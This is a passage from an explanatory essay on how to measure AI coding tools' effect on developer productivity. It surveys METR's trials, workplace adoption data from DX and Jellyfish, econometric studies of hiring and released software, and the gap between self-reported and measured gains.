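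If the same task takes 6 hours with AI, the saving is 25% compared with the engineer of 2024 and 70% compared with today's engineer working without it. The 25% is what AI has added since people worked without it, so it is the figure to use when comparing the pace of research with its historical rate. A company would lose the 70% saving if its AI tools stopped working tomorrow, and a trial that takes AI away from current users measures something close to this. Loss of practice would therefore lead such a trial to overstate AI's contribution to progress, while withheld tasks lead it to understate that contribution. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to tell which is larger.

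*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong essay, suggests comparing people using one generation of AI with people using the next, since researchers can keep creating new tasks for this comparison. The essay also considers using old records of people doing tasks without AI. But those records are going out of date, and AI can now do many of the tasks alone, so researchers can learn little from them about people and AI working together.

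METR tried such a comparison in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) run as fast as possible.

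Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4). This figure compares the time participants needed with each model. It does not measure how much faster the finished script ran, or how much more productive Fable 5 makes researchers than they would be without AI.

The design avoids several of the problems above. Nobody had to work without AI, so heavy users had less reason to stay away, and nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. Limiting people's active time also deals with the confusion over agents that run in the background. But it doesn't account for the computing power the agents use. A model that works alone for longer between instructions may reach the target in fewer human hours but use more computing power, which matters in a lab where it is scarce.

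The 1.8 ratio comes from a single task on which progress is unusually easy to measure. A participant can time the script after every change to see whether it helped, and an agent can do the same many times without supervision. Choosing a research question or interpreting a confusing result can't be scored so quickly. The ratio also depends on the target METR set. Improvements to a script usually get harder to find, so using the performance Opus 4.6 users reached after two hours as the target could give a different ratio. METR described the work as a pilot of the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts. The result is better evidence that such a trial can work than that one model is 1.8 times as useful as another.

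Multiplying these ratios together may give a poor estimate of the uplift over no AI. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2 with Opus 4.6, and multiplying that by 1.8 gives 3.6, but this combines a self-report about a whole job with a measurement on a single task. Errors multiply too, so if both factors are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. A chain of comparisons would be more convincing if each trial reused some tasks from the one before and the first trial had a true no-AI group.

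Adoption also changes which tasks people do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes uplift on the old mix of tasks, uplift on the new mix, and uplift in value. Suppose a developer used to spend 20 hours a week on design and 20 on routine coding, and AI makes the routine coding five times as fast. The old week's work now takes 24 hours, an uplift of 1.67. If the developer still spends 20 hours on each, they do five times as much routine coding, and the whole week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI. On that new mix of tasks, the uplift is 3. The gain in value probably lies between the two, because the extra code is worth less than the code the developer chose to write before.

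A trial in which people submit all the tasks they currently plan to do tends to produce a result closer to the higher figure. Some of METR's participants said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited agents. A trial on a task that researchers chose measures neither figure unless the task resembles a known share of people's work.

### What a trial should report about adoption

Most of these problems are easier to handle if researchers publish a few facts about adoption along with the result.

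| Fact to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Share of each group that used AI, averaged over the period, and what counted as use | Convert the effect of the offer into the effect of using the tool |
| Amount of use, in hours or tasks | Tell regular users from people who tried the tool once |
| Tools, model versions and dates | Decide whether the result still applies |
| Participants' previous experience with AI | Judge whether they were still learning, or had lost practice at working without it |
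| Number of people invited, and how many declined because of the no-AI condition | Judge which developers are missing |
| Share of work withheld, in hours it would take without AI, and the expected saving on it | Estimate or at least limit the effect of missing tasks |
| Tasks abandoned after assignment, by group | Check whether the groups were still comparable |
| Pay, and whether it was hourly | Compare participants' incentives across trials |
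| What the comparison group could use | Know what the effect is relative to |
| How participants counted time while agents were running | Tell a saving of attention from a saving of clock time |

The comparison group needs a precise description because "no AI" can mean several things. In METR's 2025 trial, developers in the no-AI condition couldn't use chatbots or code completion based on language models, but they could use search engines, some of which run on AI.

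Which tasks participants withheld is the hardest of these facts to collect, because they have no reason to record tasks they never submit. Researchers could ask them to list all their planned work at the start of each week and forecast the time for each task with and without AI before choosing which to submit. METR's first trial already collected such forecasts for submitted tasks. Researchers could check how well forecast savings predict real ones on submitted tasks, then use that relationship to estimate the savings on withheld tasks.

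## Reading workplace data on adoption and output

Companies already record who uses AI and how much code they merge, so they can compare the two without running a trial. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, did this with data from nearly 500 companies between mid-October 2025 and the start of February 2026. According to Reock's *AI-assisted engineering*, developers who used AI tools daily merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, compared with 1.9 for weekly users, 1.6 for monthly users and 1.5 for non-users. The median for daily users was 60% higher than for non-users, but this comparison alone doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

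DX's own study over time, which followed more than 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026, found a much smaller gain. The companies' use of AI tools rose by an average of 65% during that period. In *AI and engineering velocity*, Noda reports a median rise of 7.76% in merged pull requests, with most companies gaining 5% to 15%. Reock gives the range as 10% to 15%, which is closer to the mean of about 11%.

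Noda, who runs DX, explains in Engineering Enablement's *AI productivity gains* that the developers who use AI were often already coding the most. Engineering managers are an extreme case. Those who use AI daily ship four times as much code as those who don't, but only managers who still program have a reason to open a coding tool. Employers differ too. Daily users of the assistant Tabnine merge only 1.83 pull requests a week, which Reock attributes to its popularity in large organisations, where merging takes longer.

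The non-users are also a small and changing group. Only 7.3% of developers had no recorded use in a month, and people with no usage data still reported saving 3.3 hours a week with AI, presumably through personal accounts. In a single quarter, the non-users' median rose from 1.2 pull requests to 1.5, a larger increase than daily users had. If the least active non-users had started using AI, the median for the remaining non-users would have risen even if none of them had produced more.

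Comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences between people and between employers. DX also left out companies that had gone through mergers or stock market listings. According to Reock's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, it also excluded teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers. But the study has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed over those 16 months.

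Nor does the 7.76% compare AI with no AI, because many developers were using it when the study began. Suppose the share of developers using AI rose from 50% to 82.5%, which is a 65% increase. If AI multiplies each user's output by $1 + e$, then

$$\frac{1 + 0.825e}{1 + 0.5e} = 1.0776$$

and $e$ is about 27%. A small change in a company's output can therefore be consistent with a fairly large effect on each new user.

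DX sells measurement to companies such as Dropbox and Pinterest, so it has a commercial interest in how executives read these figures. A real but disappointing gain gives customers a reason to keep measuring. Its sample also leans towards companies that were already willing to pay for such data.

### Comparing firms before and after they adopt

Companies adopt AI at different times, so those that have not yet adopted it can serve as a comparison group for those that have. Suppose two firms each merge 100 pull requests a week. The first adopts an agent in January and merges 130 a week by June. The second doesn't adopt until July, and by June it merges 110. Subtracting the second firm's rise of 10 from the first firm's rise of 30 gives an estimated effect of 20 pull requests a week. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and a staggered one when it combines many firms with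 different adoption dates. Later adopters need to be compared with firms that have not yet adopted, because AI may still be raising output at firms that adopted earlier.

The subtraction is valid only if the first firm would also have gained 10 without the agent. That assumption fails if firms buy AI tools when they are already expanding. Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found this problem in data on 5,425 customers of GitHub's enterprise service. A simple comparison linked Copilot adoption to 1.8% more software engineers, but the adopters' engineering teams had been growing before the purchase.

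Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates on which firms' existing GitHub contracts came up for review. Firms had agreed these dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. A review raised adoption over the next 12 months by 19.3 percentage points and lowered hiring of technical staff by about 8%. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, hiring fell by 36% at the firms that adopted because of a review, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65%. There was no detectable change in departures. This better comparison suggests that jobs decreased, rather than increased as they first appeared to, but the estimate is very uncertain.

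Researchers also need the right adoption date. If some developers at the first firm were already using the agent on personal accounts before January, and this had raised the firm's pre-adoption figure from 100 merged pull requests to 110, the estimated effect falls from 20 to 10. If personal accounts also spread at the second firm and raise its June figure from 110 to 115, the estimate falls to 5. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) analyses the error of treating the periods just before the recorded date as unaffected when the change had already begun. Dating adoption too early also shrinks the estimate. If a firm buys licences in January but nobody uses them until April, researchers who date adoption from the purchase count three months without AI as "after".

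### The bottleneck in code review

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied the staggered design to 718 customers of Jellyfish, another company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Their data cover 300 million work events, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries, from about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. They argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots take, and that this has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

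| Effect of a firm's adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

The coding effects are averages over everyone at an adopting firm, including developers who never use the tool. If 60% of developers use an agent, a 23% rise in the firm's pull requests means an average rise of about 38% among users. The true effects would be even larger if developers used the tools personally before the official adoption date. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence, which misses earlier personal use.

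Chen and Stratton measured output by counting completed tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. A task counts as complete only when its code is running in the live product. Their results for agents are consistent with both no gain in completed tasks and a gain of 8%. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, to check whether firms were completing the same number of tasks but bigger ones, and found no sign of this.

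Much of the extra code from agents gets held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If a team's reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and its developers submit 123, the team still finishes 100 and the queue grows by 23. If each review also takes 10% longer, the team finishes only 91, so its output falls even though its developers are coding faster.

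Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They rule out agents reducing a firm's total staff by more than 2.9% or its engineers by more than 13.8%. This doesn't contradict Raymond and Dillon, because a large fall in hiring changes headcount slowly. If a firm that normally hires 15% of its technical staff each year hires 36% fewer people, it ends the year with about 5% fewer technical staff than it would have had. At firms like those in Raymond and Dillon's sample, where technical staff are about 12% of the workforce, total employment would be about 0.6% lower.

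### From lines of code to released software

Public code shows an even steeper drop between writing software and shipping it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with confidential usage data from Microsoft. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives the headline results as up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. (A release is a packaged version of a program that its developers publish for others to use.)

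The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier activity.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents supervised in real time | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
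| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | +30% |

The 180% rise in commits is the sum of three effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, who were making about 21 a week. Weighting developers by their earlier commits reduces the combined increase from 180% to roughly 105%.

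Demirer and colleagues took an unusual precaution against hidden AI use by pairing each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. But their adoption dates have a different weakness. They date Claude Code adoption from a developer's first commit to the file that instructs the agent, and people often set up a new tool at the start of a busy spell. To measure the effect of this timing, they ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that has nothing to do with AI, and found that its adopters were still making 23% more commits months later. Docker itself may increase commits, so the timing of busy spells accounts for at most about 23 points of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

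The rows of the table also cover different people. The estimate for releases excludes developers who had published none in the weeks before adoption, which is most of them. The rest are probably more active, and AI raised commits by less among active developers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI's effect declined in the same way from code to releases among developers with different levels of earlier activity.

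They explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and testing. The elasticity of substitution that best fits their results is 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. With human effort fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the next stage's output by a factor of no more than

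$$(1 - \theta)^{-1/3}$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which that output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26. Multiplying the supply of code by 2.8 already gives a factor of 1.24, so better coding tools could add almost nothing more until something relieves the later stages. An elasticity of 0.25 is also lower than the 0.3 that Kwa thought implausible for Anthropic's researchers, although Kwa was comparing code with all other research work and let researchers move their time between the two.

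The number of new apps in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store has grown quickly since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. These data don't cover the internal business software that many professional developers write.

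### What people report and what transcripts add

Developers' own estimates are much larger than the changes in output at their firms. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked in three ways how much AI had changed the value of their work. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3 times, presumably because people also use AI for extra work of little value, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project.

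The differences between answers to the three value questions are harder to justify. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that AI accounted for half of its value. Answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that many people have no firm estimate to report. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may also be unusually interested in AI.

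Transcripts of coding sessions don't depend on memory. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts of each day's work. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had worked, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed a message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others ran closer to one.

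METR regards these ratios as soft upper limits on the productivity gain. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were longer. Staff also specialise, so they would have finished their own tasks faster than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates.

Even a perfectly measured ratio would apply only to the tasks people chose to give to AI, which are the ones where they expect it to help. METR's example is a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed, then four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 20/8, or 2.5.

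That calculation gives every task its full value. When METR checked eight pull requests by one employee, tasks that this person would not otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If the same share of the researcher's coding were worth nothing, the gain would be

$$\frac{0.53 \times 16 + 4}{8} \approx 1.56$$

For someone who spends half the day with AI, a fourfold gain on assisted tasks could mean an overall gain of anywhere from about 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold. The true figure probably lies between the two, because people presumably get some benefit from the extra work. The overall gain is smaller for someone who uses AI less.

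### Are the gains late or small?

A firm can have nearly universal adoption and large gains on tasks while its output changes little. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes a study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill that followed 16,223 developers for 43 weeks. In the weeks when developers used Copilot most, they completed about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding than in weeks without it. If total pull requests rose by only 10%, developers would be spending 21% less time coding, since 1.10/1.40 is 0.79. Noda estimates that developers spend about 14% of their time coding, or 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week, so they would save about 1.2 hours. They can easily lose that much time reviewing colleagues' extra code or waiting for agents.

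DX's respondents report saving 3.9 hours a week, more than three times as much. Either AI also saves them time on work other than coding, or they overestimate the savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

One view is that larger gains will come once companies have reorganised. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American factories between 2017 and 2021, where AI lowered productivity at first and raised it later. Jellyfish suggests that it may be too soon to see effects on what software firms deliver. The timing of the data gives this view some support. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, about a year after the first commercial coding agents appeared. In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), the AI-authored share of code rises from 24% at the end of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026, and most of that rise came after DX's longitudinal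 study ended.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that ordered its developers to double their output. Their pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.5 times the original level as they used it more. The company hit its target ten months after the order, partly by changing how it reviewed code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated checks took over much of the review work, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often, but a count of merged changes doesn't show whether the code will be harder to maintain in later years.

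The other view is that the gains are small because coding was never the main constraint, and waiting won't change that. Demirer and colleagues' low elasticity supports this view, as does their finding that Claude Code's effect on its earliest adopters' commits fell and then levelled off for months, before rising sharply when a better model arrived. Those developers seem to have gained from the new model rather than from practice. Data from the company with the doubling order suggest that practice does help, since its developers' gains grew with use even after the researchers controlled for the calendar month.

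ICLE's *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of the evidence, attributes the wide range of economic forecasts to different assumptions, such as how fast AI spreads and how far firms reorganise, rather than to conflicting data. Data on completed work could narrow the range of forecasts. If the gains are only delayed, firms that adopted agents in early 2025 should pull steadily ahead of similar firms that adopted a year later, even when both use the same models. If review and testing are limiting output, the early adopters' lead should stay small except at firms that have also sped up those stages. Until someone makes that comparison, 0% to 12% is a reasonable range for how much agents had raised completed work at adopting firms by early 2026, but forecasters have little basis for applying it to later models.
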